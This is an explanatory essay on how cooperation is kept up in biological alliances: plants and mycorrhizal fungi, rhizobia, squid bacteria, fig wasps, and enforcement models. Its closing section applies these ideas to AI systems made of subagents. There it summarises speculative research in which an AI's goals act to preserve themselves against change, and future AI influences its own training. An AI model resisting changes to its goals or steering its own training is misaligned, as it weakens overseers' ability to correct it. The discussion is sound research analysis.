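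Arbuscular fungi receive about 6 per cent of the carbon their plants fix and can deliver almost all the phosphorus the plants need, according to estimates in *What determines transfer of carbon from plants to mycorrhizal fungi?* (Bunn, Corrêa and colleagues, 2024). Ectomycorrhizal fungi, which wrap around the root tips of many trees without entering the cells, receive about 13 per cent.

Arbuscular fungi cannot make their own fatty acids, so in nature they need a living plant, but any of several plants will do. Kiers and van der Heijden (2006), in *Mutualistic Stability in the Arbuscular Mycorrhizal Symbiosis*, point out that the partnership has none of the constraints thought to stabilize cooperation in other well-known cases. A plant could take phosphorus from a network of hyphae that only its neighbours feed.

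Relatedness among the plants may reduce this problem. File, Klironomos and colleagues (2012), in *Plant Kin Recognition Enhances Abundance of Symbiotic Microbial Partner*, found that common ragweed had larger fungal networks and more heavily colonized roots when it grew with siblings than with unrelated ragweed. But relatedness cannot help when plants share fungi with other species, as they often do.

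### How a market differs from a repeated game

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can respond to a cheating partner only by cheating in return. Biological market theory, which Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein put forward in 1994, adds a choice of partners. It treats two kinds of organism as traders that exchange goods at an exchange rate, such as the units of carbon a fungus receives for each unit of phosphorus.

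A plant and a fungus can both gain from trade if each can obtain one of the goods using fewer resources than the other. Suppose a plant would use 4 units of carbon to grow enough root to gather one unit of phosphorus, while a fungus would use 1 unit of carbon to gather the same amount. Both are better off if the plant gives the fungus between 1 and 4 units of carbon for each unit of phosphorus. This explains why trade is worthwhile, but not why a fungus that has already received the carbon should hand over the phosphorus.

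Competition between fungi can explain it. Suppose that a plant has n fungi, that each delivers 5 units of phosphorus, and that the plant gives out 5n units of carbon in proportion to what each delivers. One fungus now cuts its delivery to 4 units. If it is the plant's only fungus, it still gets 5 units of carbon. If there are two, it gets 10 × 4/9, or 4.44, and if there are ten, it gets 50 × 4/49, or 4.08. If the phosphorus it keeps is worth 0.7 units of carbon to it, withholding pays with one or two fungi but not with ten. For a small cut, the carbon lost per unit of phosphorus withheld is

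(c/p)(n − 1)/n,

where c is the carbon each fungus normally receives and p is the phosphorus it delivers. The loss is zero for a single fungus and approaches the full price, c/p, as competitors are added.

The plant in this example needs no memory of earlier dealings, because it only has to respond to current deliveries. In a repeated game, a defector loses the same partner's future cooperation, so cooperation depends on δ, the probability of another round. In a market, a defector loses trade to a competitor, so cooperation depends on whether a competitor exists and how easily the plant can redirect its carbon. Switching to a better offer also isn't punishment, because the trader that switches benefits regardless of what happens to the partner it leaves.

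*Restricting mutualistic partners to enforce trade reliance* (Wyatt, Kiers and colleagues, 2016) presents a model in which selection can favour organisms that restrict their partners' own access to a resource, because this makes what they supply more valuable. In the model, cooperation then survives in conditions where it would otherwise collapse, although the restricted partner sometimes ends up worse off.

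Markets and reciprocity can overlap. If a plant keeps responding to the same fungus, and the fungus regains its carbon supply by delivering more nutrients, the exchange works much like tit for tat. Some mycorrhiza researchers have described their market models as tit for tat, so it is easy to mistake evidence of partner choice for evidence of reciprocity.

### The reciprocal rewards experiment

The best-known evidence that plants and fungi respond to each other comes from *Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis* (Kiers, Duhamel and colleagues, 2011). The study compared *Glomus intraradices*, which readily passes phosphorus to plants, with two closely related arbuscular fungi, *G. custos* and *G. aggregatum*, which pass on less.

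MykoWeb's *Fair Trade Fungi* describes experiments in which researchers grew barrel medick with more than one species of mycorrhizal fungus on its roots and supplied it with carbon dioxide containing carbon-13, a heavy form of carbon. They then extracted RNA from the roots and separated it by fungal species. The RNA of the more generous species contained a higher proportion of carbon-13, so more of the plant's recent carbon had gone to that species.

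This result could also arise if plants favour *G. intraradices* for some reason unrelated to phosphorus. To test this, the researchers grew roots and fungi in dishes with three compartments, which let them change what one partner offered. In one set of dishes, a root fed sugar labelled with radioactive carbon was connected to fungus with phosphate and fungus without it. *G. intraradices* received significantly more carbon where it had phosphate, but *G. aggregatum* did not.

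The other set reversed the arrangement by connecting a fungus with radioactive phosphorus to one root with plenty of sugar and another with little. With both species, more phosphorus reached the arbuscules in the root with more sugar. But *G. intraradices* kept more of it in short chains that were readily available to the plant, whereas *G. aggregatum* kept more in long chains that the plant could not use. This hoarding may explain why extra phosphate did not bring *G. aggregatum* more carbon.

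Kiers and colleagues concluded that both partners control the exchange, so the plant cannot "enslave" the fungus. The dish experiments are good evidence that the flow in each direction depends on supply from the other side, but weaker evidence that either partner responds to the exchange itself. The flows could also be linked because phosphate can make a fungus grow and take up more sugar, and sugar gives it more energy for moving phosphorus. The result for *G. aggregatum* counts somewhat against the simplest version of this explanation, since that fungus had phosphate too, but a fungus that stores its phosphate may also grow less.

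Ji and Bever (2016), in *Plant preferential allocation and fungal reward decline with soil phosphorus*, also found that a plant sent more carbon to the roots with the better fungus. They divided the plant's roots between two fungi and traced carbon and phosphorus. The plant's preference weakened as the soil's phosphorus increased. A market would produce this pattern, because phosphorus is worth less to a plant that already has plenty.

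### Phosphorus moves towards scarcity

If plants short of phosphorus give more carbon for it, a fungus could gain by moving phosphorus to where it is scarce. Whiteside, Werner and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Mycorrhizal Fungi Respond to Resource Inequality by Moving Phosphorus* by labelling phosphorus with quantum dots, fluorescent particles of different colours. They gave a fungus growing on a cultured root one patch rich in phosphorus and one poor in it. The fungus moved phosphorus from the rich patch towards the poor one. When the patches were more unequal, it also passed more phosphorus to the root in total and stored less.

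*Rhizophagus irregularis*, a common arbuscular fungus, changes how it supplies phosphorus to roots when the supply changes suddenly. In *Mycorrhizal fungi control phosphorus value in trade symbiosis with host roots*, researchers cut off part of the fungus's network to imitate an economic crash, and the fungus supplied the root from nearer stores. When they added phosphorus to imitate a boom, the fungus kept the surplus until the root's demand rose.

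These results fit the idea that the fungus supplies more nutrients where it gets more in return for them. However, a substance also tends to move from where it is abundant to where something is using it up, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the fungus was responding to what it got in return. Bunn and colleagues add that such tracers are useful only if they move as the real nutrients do.

Imaging has since shown how the networks grow. Oyarte Galvez, Bisot and colleagues (2025), in *A travelling-wave strategy for plant–fungal trade*, built a robot that photographed fungi on cultured carrot roots every two hours and followed about 500,000 tips and junctions. The fungi, two strains of *R. irregularis* and one of *R. aggregatum*, spread as a wave. In one of the *R. irregularis* strains, the front advanced by about 280 micrometres an hour. Behind the front, hyphae fused and the network stopped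 getting denser, at about a tenth of the density reached by networks of fungi that live without plants.

A thin, fast-expanding network uses little carbon and keeps reaching soil that still has phosphorus. In a model by Oyarte Galvez and colleagues, faster expansion at the same density lowered the carbon used per unit of phosphorus. Fusions between fungal filaments also formed loops that shortened the routes between distant parts of the network. The researchers scored the efficiency of these routes on a scale where 0 is the shortest network joining all the points and 1 is a dense mesh. As the network aged, efficiency between any two points rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, while efficiency back to the root stayed near 0.5. This left the older network better placed to supply any new root it met.

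But each dish had only one root compartment, so the experiment could not show whether the fungus favours one plant over another. The density limit was also the same on larger and smaller roots, and even without a root when the researchers fed the fungus a fatty acid. Selection seems to have given the fungus a way of growing that suits trade, rather than a response to what a particular plant provides.

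### When giving more brings less

Plants that share a fungal network can get very different returns on the carbon they supply. Walder, Niemann and colleagues (2012), in *Mycorrhizal Networks*, grew flax and sorghum together with a common fungus and traced carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus. Flax supplied little carbon and sorghum far more, but with one of the two fungi tested, flax obtained up to 94 per cent of the nitrogen and phosphorus the network delivered.

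Sorghum should have received most of the phosphorus if plants were supplied in proportion to the carbon they gave. Florian Walder and Marcel van der Heijden argued in 2015 that the identity of the partners matters more than reciprocal rewards, and that a shared network makes it hard for a plant to monitor what it receives. Kiers and colleagues replied in 2016 that market theory never required a tight link between the flows of carbon and phosphorus, and that prices in a market are expected to vary. Sorghum may also lose little by giving up carbon, since its growth hardly suffered. The reply reconciles market theory with the sorghum result, but a theory that allows any price is harder to test unless it also predicts which price a given plant will get.

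The exchange rate between carbon and phosphorus also varies in intact plant communities. For *Carbon and phosphorus exchange rates in arbuscular mycorrhizas depend on environmental context*, Lekberg, Jansa and colleagues (2024) collected such communities from two regions whose soils differed about tenfold in available phosphorus and kept them in a glasshouse for two months. Contrary to their predictions, the fungi passed proportionally more phosphorus to plants from the richer soils. Blanketflower received more phosphorus per unit of carbon as soil phosphorus increased, but the grasses growing beside it did not.

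*Plant–fungus competition for nitrogen erases mycorrhizal growth benefits of Andropogon gerardii* reports a pot experiment in which the plants of this prairie grass that gained the most growth from their fungi did not send more carbon below ground. The amount of carbon sent below ground instead varied with the share of the plant's growth that went into roots.

The recent paper *Carbon–phosphorus exchange rate constrains density–speed trade-off in arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal growth* estimated carbon and phosphorus flows from images of growing networks and found that their ratio was similar in different fungal strains on one host. This supports proportional exchange in those cultures. But the fungus builds hyphae from carbon and absorbs phosphorus through them, so both flows could rise together without the plant rewarding the fungus.

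### Do plants give away surplus carbon?

Some plant biologists think plants supply carbon to fungi because they have a surplus, not in return for nutrients. When water or nutrients run short, a plant's growth usually slows before its photosynthesis does, so the plant makes more sugar than it can use for growth. According to the surplus-carbon hypothesis, this extra sugar goes to the roots and leaks through channels into the narrow space between plant and fungus. The fungus pumps the sugar in, which keeps the concentration in that space low, so more leaks out. The carbon would therefore go to whichever fungus takes up sugar fastest, regardless of what that fungus delivers to the plant.

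In one version of the hypothesis, the fungus acts as an extension of the root. A plant short of phosphorus sends more carbon below ground, the fungus grows and collects more phosphorus, and the plant then uses more of its sugar for its own growth. In another version, proposed by Cindy Prescott and colleagues in 2020, the plant is mainly disposing of sugar that would otherwise interfere with photosynthesis, and any phosphorus it gets back is coincidental. Both versions imply that feeding the fungus never reduces the plant's growth.

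Bunn and colleagues found 13 papers, some with several trials, in which two or more fungi colonized the same plant at the same level of resources. Plants gave more carbon to the more helpful fungus in eight trials and did not in seven. In three others the fungi did not differ in what they delivered, and another four were unclear. So plants do not always favour the better fungus. Nor do the eight positive trials prove that plants reward it, because the better fungus may also have taken up sugar fastest. None of the papers measured all the carbon each fungus used, including what it breathed out.

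Whether plants favour the better fungus seems to depend on the distance between the fungi. In experiments that varied this distance, plants favoured the better fungus when the fungi were on separate parts of the root system, but not when they were mixed. In nature, at least four species can live in 5 centimetres of root, so a plant that directs carbon only to whole sections of root would often feed poor fungi along with good ones. In peas, poor rhizobia get similar protection when they share a nodule with better ones.

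Shade provides another test, because a shaded plant should have little carbon to spare. Bunn and colleagues combined results from 43 papers in which researchers had reduced light by 10 to 98 per cent. Shaded plants with fungi still grew more than shaded plants without them, so the benefits exceeded any loss of carbon, but there may still have been a loss. Fertilized plants are a better test because they need the fungus's nutrients less. If feeding the fungus reduced growth, fertilized plants in shade should have been smaller with fungi than without. Overall they were not, but this comparison rests on only nine papers. Nearly all the data also come from arbuscular fungi, and measuring growth may not reveal a loss of stored reserves.

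The known biochemistry favours the surplus carbon hypothesis, though not decisively. Bunn and colleagues found no report that phosphorus or nitrogen from the fungus directly controls the plant's sugar channels. When researchers reduced a plant's ability to take up nitrogen from the fungus, colonization did not fall. But plants also supply fats, at least partly by active transport, which they could in principle regulate. Oyarte Galvez and colleagues also note that arbuscules collapse early if the fungus supplies too little phosphorus, which is a local response even if it doesn't work by closing a sugar channel.

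A decisive experiment would use a fungus that takes a lot of carbon but provides little. In *Symbiont identity matters*, Lendenmann, Thonar and colleagues (2011) studied such a fungus, *Gigaspora margarita*, on barrel medick. It drew heavily on the plant's carbon and gave almost no phosphorus, yet the plants were not significantly smaller, apparently because the extra demand raised their photosynthesis. This fits well with the idea that plants give fungi surplus carbon. But each plant had only one fungus, so the experiment does not show what a plant would do if it also had a better one.

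The surplus-carbon hypothesis explains how carbon moves today, but not why generous fungi evolved. Bunn and colleagues suggest that healthier plants have more to give their fungi. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co-evolution model explains mutualism stability* (Grasso, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) shows that such feedback can keep a partnership stable without partner choice, although some simulated partnerships died out or went through a period of parasitism. As with rhizobia, the feedback should be weaker where many fungi share a plant.

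### How much of this is reciprocity?

Shared fate explains little of the cooperation between plants and mycorrhizal fungi, because the fungus can leave descendants through other plants and most plants can survive without any one fungus. There is no sign of policing either, since a plant that shifts carbon to a better fungus gains directly from the phosphorus that fungus supplies.

A single arbuscule usually lasts only days, but a root and a fungus can stay connected and exchange nutrients for weeks or longer, so they interact repeatedly and for long enough to reciprocate. Rhizobia in a nodule cannot retaliate when the plant cuts their oxygen, but a fungus connected to several roots can send its phosphorus elsewhere, according to Discover's *The world's biggest market and it's underground*.

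Some plants nevertheless take carbon from fungi that other plants feed, and give none in return. Merckx (2024) argues in *Mycoheterotrophy in the wood wide web* that these plants are natural evidence for shared networks, though biologists dispute how extensive such networks are in forests. These plants have evolved ways around whatever control fungi have over their partners.

In the 2011 cultures, plants gave more carbon to fungi that had phosphorus to deliver, and fungi gave more phosphorus to roots that had carbon to deliver. This is closer to reciprocity than anything found among genes, mitochondria or body cells, but the researchers tested the two responses in separate dishes. To show reciprocity, they would have to follow one pair over time, reduce what the fungus delivers, and see whether the plant gives less. They would then have to see whether the fungus delivers more and regains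 its carbon. Without such an experiment, the evidence better supports a market, in which both sides can sometimes direct resources to better partners. The surplus-carbon hypothesis remains a serious alternative even to the market explanation.

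## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below answers the four questions from the opening section for each of the eight cases.

| Case | Can a part reproduce other than through the whole? | Do the same partners meet again? | Does anything remember and respond to past conduct? | Who pays for suppression, and who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes under meiosis | No, but a driver gets into more than its share of gametes | Linked genes do; unlinked genes soon separate | No | The whole organism loses a little fitness; the suppressor gains with the other unlinked genes |
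| Transposable elements | Rarely, by moving to another species; they mostly gain by adding copies within the genome | Yes, but sex keeps mixing them | piRNAs preserve an element's sequence, not the harm it did | Silencing can harm nearby host genes; the carrier's genes gain |
| Mitochondria | No, but they can displace others in the same maternal line | Yes with each other, briefly with any one nuclear gene | No, though some cells favour working mtDNA | Nuclear genes pay at first; their later copies gain |
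| Cells after a single-cell bottleneck | Body cells cannot, unless bodies fuse or mix | Yes, for the life of the body | No | The bottleneck itself involves no policing |
| Snowflake yeast and *Volvox* | Yeast cells can in principle; *Volvox* body cells only if they lose *regA* | Yes, while the group lasts | No | No known policing; cells restrain themselves and relatives gain |
| Cancer | Very rarely, as a transmissible cancer | Yes | Immune cells remember proteins, not behaviour | The body loses cells and resources; its germ cells gain |
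| Legumes and rhizobia | Yes, in the soil and on other plants | Yes, for weeks | The plant responds to each nodule; the bacteria probably do not respond in turn | The plant gains at once by moving resources |
| Plants and mycorrhizal fungi | Yes, through other plants | Yes, often for weeks | Both sides may respond to current supply | No known policing; each side gains by favouring better partners |

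Policing appears mainly where parts depend on the organism but can still take more than their share of its reproduction, as meiotic drivers and cancer cells do. In a small clonal group such as a snowflake yeast cluster, a selfish cell has little to gain, and nobody has found policing there. Where partners can reproduce through other plants, as rhizobia and mycorrhizal fungi can, the plant defends itself mainly by favouring the better partners. Repeated meetings explain much less of the cooperation, because partners stay together in nearly every case, yet only between plants and mycorrhizal fungi might both sides adjust what they give to what they get.

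Shared inheritance and enforcement usually occur together inside organisms, so we cannot tell from these cases how much each contributes to cooperation on its own. Separating their effects requires an experiment that changes how partners are transmitted, or an alliance that has only one of the two mechanisms.

### Changing how a symbiont spreads

The virus f1 infects the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* without killing it. An infected cell grows more slowly, passes the virus to its daughter cells and releases viruses that can infect other cells. In 1991 James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice reported an experiment that controlled these two routes. When the virus could spread only from parent to daughter cells, variants that did less harm took over, because their hosts multiplied faster. When it could also infect new hosts, more harmful variants persisted.

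In *Virulence evolution in a virus obeys a trade-off*, Messenger, Molineux and Bull (1999) made a virus alternate between vertical and horizontal transmission. When the periods of vertical transmission were longer, the virus evolved to do less harm to its host but also produced fewer new viruses.

A similar experiment used a partner that normally helps its host. Jellyfish of the genus *Cassiopea* house single-celled algae that feed them sugars from photosynthesis. Sachs and Wilcox (2005), in *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*, passed the algae either from parent jellyfish to offspring or between unrelated jellyfish. The algae that spread between unrelated hosts multiplied and left their hosts at higher rates, and those hosts grew and reproduced less.

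Both experiments are good evidence that shared inheritance can favour restraint without any change in enforcement. Any control the jellyfish had over their algae was available in both treatments, and it did not prevent the shift to parasitism. But wild jellyfish mostly pick up their algae from seawater, and the algae still help them, so shared inheritance cannot be the only thing that keeps the algae cooperative. Sachs and Wilcox also found a trade-off between harm to the host and the algae's own success, which may limit how harmful the algae become.

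Vertical transmission can also change the host. *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus* reports that a virus passed on through seeds became less harmful and the plants became more resistant to it. The model in *Vertical transmission does not always lead to benign pathogen–host associations* suggests why both might happen. A host that passes an infection to its offspring gains more by clearing it. If the host's defences become strong enough, they can favour more harmful pathogens, reversing the usual effect of vertical transmission.

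### A squid and its luminous bacteria

Each young Hawaiian bobtail squid takes in its partner, the bacterium *Vibrio fischeri*, from the sea rather than inheriting it, and houses it in a light organ on its underside. The bacteria get nutrients, and their light probably hides the squid's shadow on moonlit nights. Every dawn the squid expels most of the bacteria, which can then colonize other squid.

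A single mutation can stop a bacterium from producing light, which saves it energy. Ågren and colleagues describe several ways the squid keeps such mutants rare. It favours *V. fischeri* over other species when bacteria enter the light organ, and its enzymes are thought to produce compounds toxic to bacteria that do not glow.

Their model shows why this matters. Suppose producing light lowers a bacterium's fitness by 0.25, and a completely dark squid has a 0.75 chance of being eaten, which also kills its bacteria. A bacterium that stops producing light saves the whole 0.25. The extra danger to the squid falls on all the bacteria, so it counts against the mutant only in proportion to relatedness, r. With r = 0.1, that is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, which is less than 0.25, so dark mutants spread.

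Now let the squid detect and kill a fraction a of the dark bacteria. Darkness stops paying when

a + 0.075(1 − a) ≥ 0.25,

which is true once a reaches about 0.19. If enforcement lowers the squid's own fitness by 0.05 per unit, selection favours more of it whenever more than about 7 per cent of the bacteria are dark (0.05/0.75). When almost all of them glow, enforcement is no longer worth its cost and may decline until dark mutants return. A steady supply of new mutants and unsuitable bacteria from the sea could prevent this cycle.

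Ågren and colleagues conclude that enforcement alone can make an alliance as cooperative as a single individual. With the illustrative numbers used here, the partial relatedness of the bacteria in a squid's light organ would not be enough to make them cooperate. The organ has six chambers, each founded by one or two cells. Even if only six cells founded the whole population in equal shares, r would be about 0.17, and the shared danger would count for only 0.125 against a saving of 0.25. These numbers do not measure how strong enforcement is in real squid, but the squid is still the best evidence that close cooperation does not require partners to inherit each other.

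### Fig trees that drop unpollinated figs

Fig wasps lay their eggs in some of the flowers inside a fig, and their larvae use up seeds the tree could have produced. In return the wasps bring pollen, but a wasp can lay eggs without pollinating. If it does, the tree may drop the fig with the larvae inside.

In 2010 Charlotte Jandér and Edward Allen Herre reported a comparison of several fig species in Panama. They introduced wasps with and without pollen into figs and measured how many offspring each kind produced. They also counted how many wild wasps carried no pollen. Wild wasps were more likely to carry pollen in the fig species that penalized non-pollinators more heavily.

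This comparison is stronger evidence for enforcement than the success of any one species, because the strength of sanctions varies between species while their way of life stays much the same. If the wasps' cooperation determined the strength of sanctions instead, we would expect the opposite pattern, because cooperative wasps would weaken selection for sanctions, as cooperative bacteria do in the squid model. But the comparison covers few species, and they may differ in other ways.

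Sanctions also don't stop a wasp that pollinates from laying eggs in too many flowers. Dunn, Segar and colleagues (2008), in *A Role for Parasites in Stabilising the Fig-Pollinator Mutualism*, propose that parasitic wasps limit this. The parasites attack from outside the fig and reach larvae in the outer flowers more easily, so pollinators do better to lay in the inner flowers and leave the outer ones to produce seeds. The parasites protect the tree's seeds as a by-product, with no enforcement by the tree.

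### How widespread is enforcement?

Ågren and colleagues surveyed cooperation in genomes, cells, bodies, animal societies and partnerships between species, and found enforcement in all of them. Much of their evidence comes from cases where enforcement is weak or missing. The plant *Arabis alpina* has partly lost the ability to silence its retrotransposons, and its genome now contains more DNA derived from transposable elements than some related species have in their entire genomes. In some stingless bees, larvae can control whether they become queens or workers. About a fifth of the female larvae become queens, far more than the colony needs, and the workers kill the surplus.

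The survey shows how widely enforcement occurs, but not how often cooperation depends on it. Ågren and colleagues acknowledge that biologists have found enforcement only where they have looked for it. Alliances without enforcement may also have died out, leaving only the survivors to study. Ågren and colleagues also define enforcement broadly, which makes it easier to find examples everywhere.

They define enforcement through the selfishness an individual experiences from its partners:

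y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₙzₙ.

Here zᵢ is the selfishness of partner i, and βᵢ is how strongly the individual interacts with it. An action is enforcement if it lowers y and evolved at least partly for that reason. Suppose a host interacts equally with two symbionts, one with a selfishness of 0 and the other of 1, so y is 0.5. The host can reduce y to 0.1 by having nine tenths of its interactions with the first symbiont, which is partner choice. It can also reduce y to 0.1 by interacting equally with both and lowering the second one's selfishness to 0.2, which Ågren and colleagues call partner manipulation.

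### A boat to protect

Biologists often explain cooperation by saying that the parts are in the same boat. Using a model of molecules replicating inside a primitive cell, Ågren and colleagues argue that being in the same boat does not prevent conflict, but does give the parts "a boat to protect".

A molecule can use a catalyst to make extra copies of itself at the expense of the others. Its tendency to do so is z. It can also spend a fraction a of its time holding on to the catalyst without replicating, which keeps the others from using it. With Z and A as the averages in the cell, its fitness is

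w = [A + (1 − A) × z(1 − Ca)/(Z(1 − CA))] × [1 − (1 − A)Z].

The first bracket is the molecule's share of the cell's reproduction, where C measures how much enforcement slows the molecule's own replication. The second bracket is the success of the whole cell, which all its molecules share.

In Frank's model, selfishness without enforcement settles at 1 − r. If r = 0.25, selfishness is 0.75 and every molecule has a fitness of 0.25. All the molecules depend on the same cell, but that shared dependence preserves only a quarter of what the cell could produce.

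Suppose C = 0.1 and a rare mutant with a = 0.1 appears. Relatives in the cell share the mutation, so the cell's average enforcement is 0.025. The mutant's share falls to about 0.993, but the cell's success rises from 0.25 to about 0.269. The mutant's fitness is 0.267, so it spreads. Selection keeps favouring more enforcement until a reaches 1, when selfish replication stops and every molecule has a fitness of 1.

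If enforcement did not improve the cell's success, the second bracket would stay at 0.25. The mutant would still have the smaller share, so its fitness would be 0.248 and it would die out. When enforcement does improve it, then for small a the mutant's share falls by a proportion Ca(1 − r) and the cell's success rises by a(1 − r). Enforcement therefore spreads whenever C is below 1, but only if the molecules share in the cell's success.

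This supports the argument about the boat, but the model makes enforcement unusually easy. The disadvantage of enforcing affects only how the molecules share the cell's reproduction, and it disappears from the formula once all of them enforce equally. A real cell would probably replicate more slowly if its molecules spent their time blocking a catalyst. In Frank's version, policing reduces the member's total vigour, and it spreads only if this reduction is below 1 − r.

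The other models lead to the same general conclusion but differ in the details. In the model of early mitochondria, "killer" mitochondria destroy those of the other gamete, and the cell dies if both gametes carry killers. A nuclear gene that removes one parent's mitochondria then spreads easily. Hadjivasiliou and colleagues found that such a gene usually stops spreading, but the mutant mitochondria in their model did much less immediate damage.

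For cancer, self-destruction of mutant cells starts to spread when the number of cells times the chance of a cancerous mutation per division exceeds the cost. Ågren and colleagues estimate that chance at 1.1 in ten million for early animals. If the cost is 5 per cent, the threshold is about 450,000 cells, which happens to be the size of the largest snowflake clusters described earlier. The estimate depends on a guess about how many mutations cause cancer, but it suggests why small clonal groups might have no defences against cheating cells.

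Enforcement can also remain incomplete. Some insects cut through the side of a flower and take nectar without collecting pollen. In one version of the model, robbing takes half the effort of a normal visit, and a plant that fully protected its flowers would lose half of them. Insects then benefit equally from trying to rob and from visiting normally when the plant blocks half of all robbery attempts. At that level, the plant has no net gain from adding protection when half the insects try to rob, so a quarter of visits end in successful robbery.

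All six models predict enforcement over a wide range of conditions, but each assumes that mutation can produce an effective means of enforcement. In nature, that may be the hardest step. Scott and West's results for distorters depend on the same step.

### Is policing reciprocity under another name?

Policing and reciprocity both reduce the benefit of selfishness, so they might be the same thing. Ågren and colleagues classify both reciprocal altruism and the silencing of transposable elements as partner manipulation, a form of enforcement.

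Engelhardt and Taborsky (2020), in *Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation*, criticize this use of "enforcement". In a reply published with the paper, Ågren, Davies and Foster summarize its two objections: "enforcement" ordinarily means using force to benefit oneself at another's expense, and a theory must distinguish between encouraging cooperation with help and encouraging it with harm.

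Ågren and colleagues answer that the everyday definition would also cover predators and parasites. They add that help and harm can have the same effect on cooperation. A mammal can make a useful gut microbe more common by feeding it or by poisoning its competitors.

The reply is convincing about the word, since a technical term can have a technical meaning, but less so as a reason to ignore differences between mechanisms. Naef and Taborsky (2020), in *Commodity-specific punishment for experimentally induced defection in cooperatively breeding fish*, studied a cichlid in which subordinate fish help to raise a breeding pair's young. They prevented subordinates from giving two kinds of help, separately and together, and found that the group regulated the two in different ways. An experiment that recorded only whether the fish enforced cooperation would have missed this difference.

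Merging policing with reciprocity would hide larger differences. Reciprocity depends on the chance that the same partners will meet again, which is not part of the condition for policing. If each partnership lasted a single round, reciprocity would collapse, but a gene that suppresses a meiotic driver would still gain in that generation. Relatedness sets the limit on policing in Frank's model but is absent from the basic repeated-game model of reciprocity.

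Reciprocity depends on the target's ability to respond, but policing does not. Ågren and colleagues note that tit for tat can enforce cooperation only if the partner reciprocates too. Killing a tumour cell works even if the cell could never have changed its behaviour. Someone who mistook this killing for reciprocity might expect longer relationships or a better memory of past conduct to improve cooperation, when the body needs to detect and stop the tumour.

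Under reciprocity, a partner benefits from cooperating for as long as the exchange continues, whereas policing can leave the selfish tendency intact or, as in Frank's model, even let it grow. Selfishness can then return if suppression fails. "Enforcement" is a useful term for the whole family, but anyone who claims that enforcement maintains an alliance should therefore specify which kind.

### When does a group count as one agent?

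A biologist may say that a bird builds a nest to raise more young. This treats the bird as a single agent with one goal, even though its genes and cells can have conflicting interests. In 2009 Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen argued that the same language is justified for a group only when there is no selection within it, either because its members are clones or because something has fully suppressed competition between them. In both cases, a member can gain only by increasing the group's reproduction, so selection shapes the members as if the group were maximizing it.

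Few real groups meet this condition exactly. The cells of a human body are nearly identical genetically, but mutant stem cells still compete in the testes. The squid's luminous bacteria also fall short, because strains that glow equally well can still compete for room in the light organ. The condition is more useful as an ideal for comparing groups than as a pass-or-fail test.

In the same year, David Queller and Joan Strassmann proposed a scale that allows for such intermediate cases. They rated groups separately for cooperation and conflict, and reserved the word "organism" for groups with a lot of cooperation and very little conflict. A snowflake cluster has little conflict but also little cooperation, so it is closer to a simple group. A legume and its rhizobia cooperate a great deal but have too much conflict to count as one organism.

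The two approaches can disagree because Queller and Strassmann look at how much conflict actually occurs, regardless of why it is low. On their scale, a squid with its bacteria can come close to being an organism even though the partners lack shared inheritance. The disadvantage is that a scale of present behaviour does not show whether low conflict depends on suppression that will not last.

Fromhage and Jennions (2018), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, defend treating an individual organism as an agent even though some of its genes are selfish. They imagine a rare gene that follows Mendel's rules and almost never affects the body, so its interests match those of most other genes. The organism's goal is then to leave as many copies of this gene as possible. If an animal in an ordinary sexual species has four offspring and enables a full sibling to raise two more, it leaves 0.5 × (4 + 0.5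 × 2), or 2.5 copies on average.

Fromhage and Jennions's argument allows for some selfish genes at any given time. A driver may spread and reduce the animal's fertility, but they expect genes elsewhere in the genome to neutralize it eventually. This fits most organisms better than requiring complete suppression. But neutralizing a driver can take a very long time, as the sex-ratio chromosome of *Drosophila pseudoobscura* shows.

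*The Paradox of the Organism* (2025), edited by Ågren and Manus Patten, shows that biologists and philosophers have not settled the matter. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Medicine's J. Arvid Ågren examines how organisms persist with internal conflicts*, the book's questions include whether an organism is really a cohesive agent and whether it is itself an ecosystem whose parts are in a continuous arms race.

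Whether to treat an organism as one agent or as a collection of parts can reasonably depend on what one wants to explain. Treating a bird as one agent is enough to explain why it builds a nest, but explaining its cancers and meiotic drivers requires looking at its parts. The choice can have practical consequences. Publishers Weekly mentions a contribution on pregnancy, in which mother and fetus have partly competing interests, and says that understanding this conflict can help doctors manage complications such as preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in the mother's blood pressure.

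## What has been inferred for AI systems made of subagents

Some AI researchers think an advanced AI system may be better described as a coalition of smaller agents, or subagents, than as a single agent. A few of them use the biology of genes and cells to predict how such a coalition would behave. The subagents might be parts of one neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights that training adjusts. They might also be separate programs, often copies of the same network, that work as a team. The biological comparison fits teams much better than the parts of one network.

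### Goals as members of a coalition

Richard Ngo's *Coalitional agency* begins with two conflicting tendencies. An agent has reason to protect its current goals, because if they change it will stop pursuing the old ones. But as it learns more, the concepts behind a goal may stop making sense. Ngo's example is a medieval believer who wants above all to get their soul into heaven, then concludes that souls don't exist. The believer could drop the goal or adapt it, for instance into avoiding torture in this life. Ngo calls the second tendency systematization, which means fitting goals into a simpler and more unified scheme. Taken to the extreme, systematization could leave an agent with one simple goal that humans would find alien.

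Ngo makes three assumptions about how an agent balances the two:

1. We can treat each goal as a subagent that pursues its own interests, including its own survival, with some awareness of its situation.
2. The agent also has a higher-level goal of systematizing its goals. Bargaining between this goal and the others shapes how the others change.
3. Outside incentives do not dominate the agent's behaviour, but they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily goals can make binding agreements.

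If these assumptions hold, a goal that gained influence early could keep it after other subagents had become far more intelligent, much as childhood goals can influence an adult. Ngo calls the idea speculative and raises objections to it. The first assumption becomes less plausible for smaller and simpler parts of a system. The second may fail because training changes a network's weights regardless of its goals, although Ngo expects future AI systems to have some influence over their own training.

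In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit calls for a mathematical theory of agents made of other agents, such as companies, states and multicellular organisms. He counts a collective as an agent if treating it as one, with beliefs and goals, helps to predict what it does. This condition is looser than Gardner and Grafen's, which rules out any selection within the group. He thinks the theory should describe the whole and its parts with the same kind of mathematical object, and should cover cases where the whole gains agency at the expense of its parts. Kulveit suggests that one part of an AI system might track helpfulness to the user and another harmlessness, and that the whole would change as they interacted.

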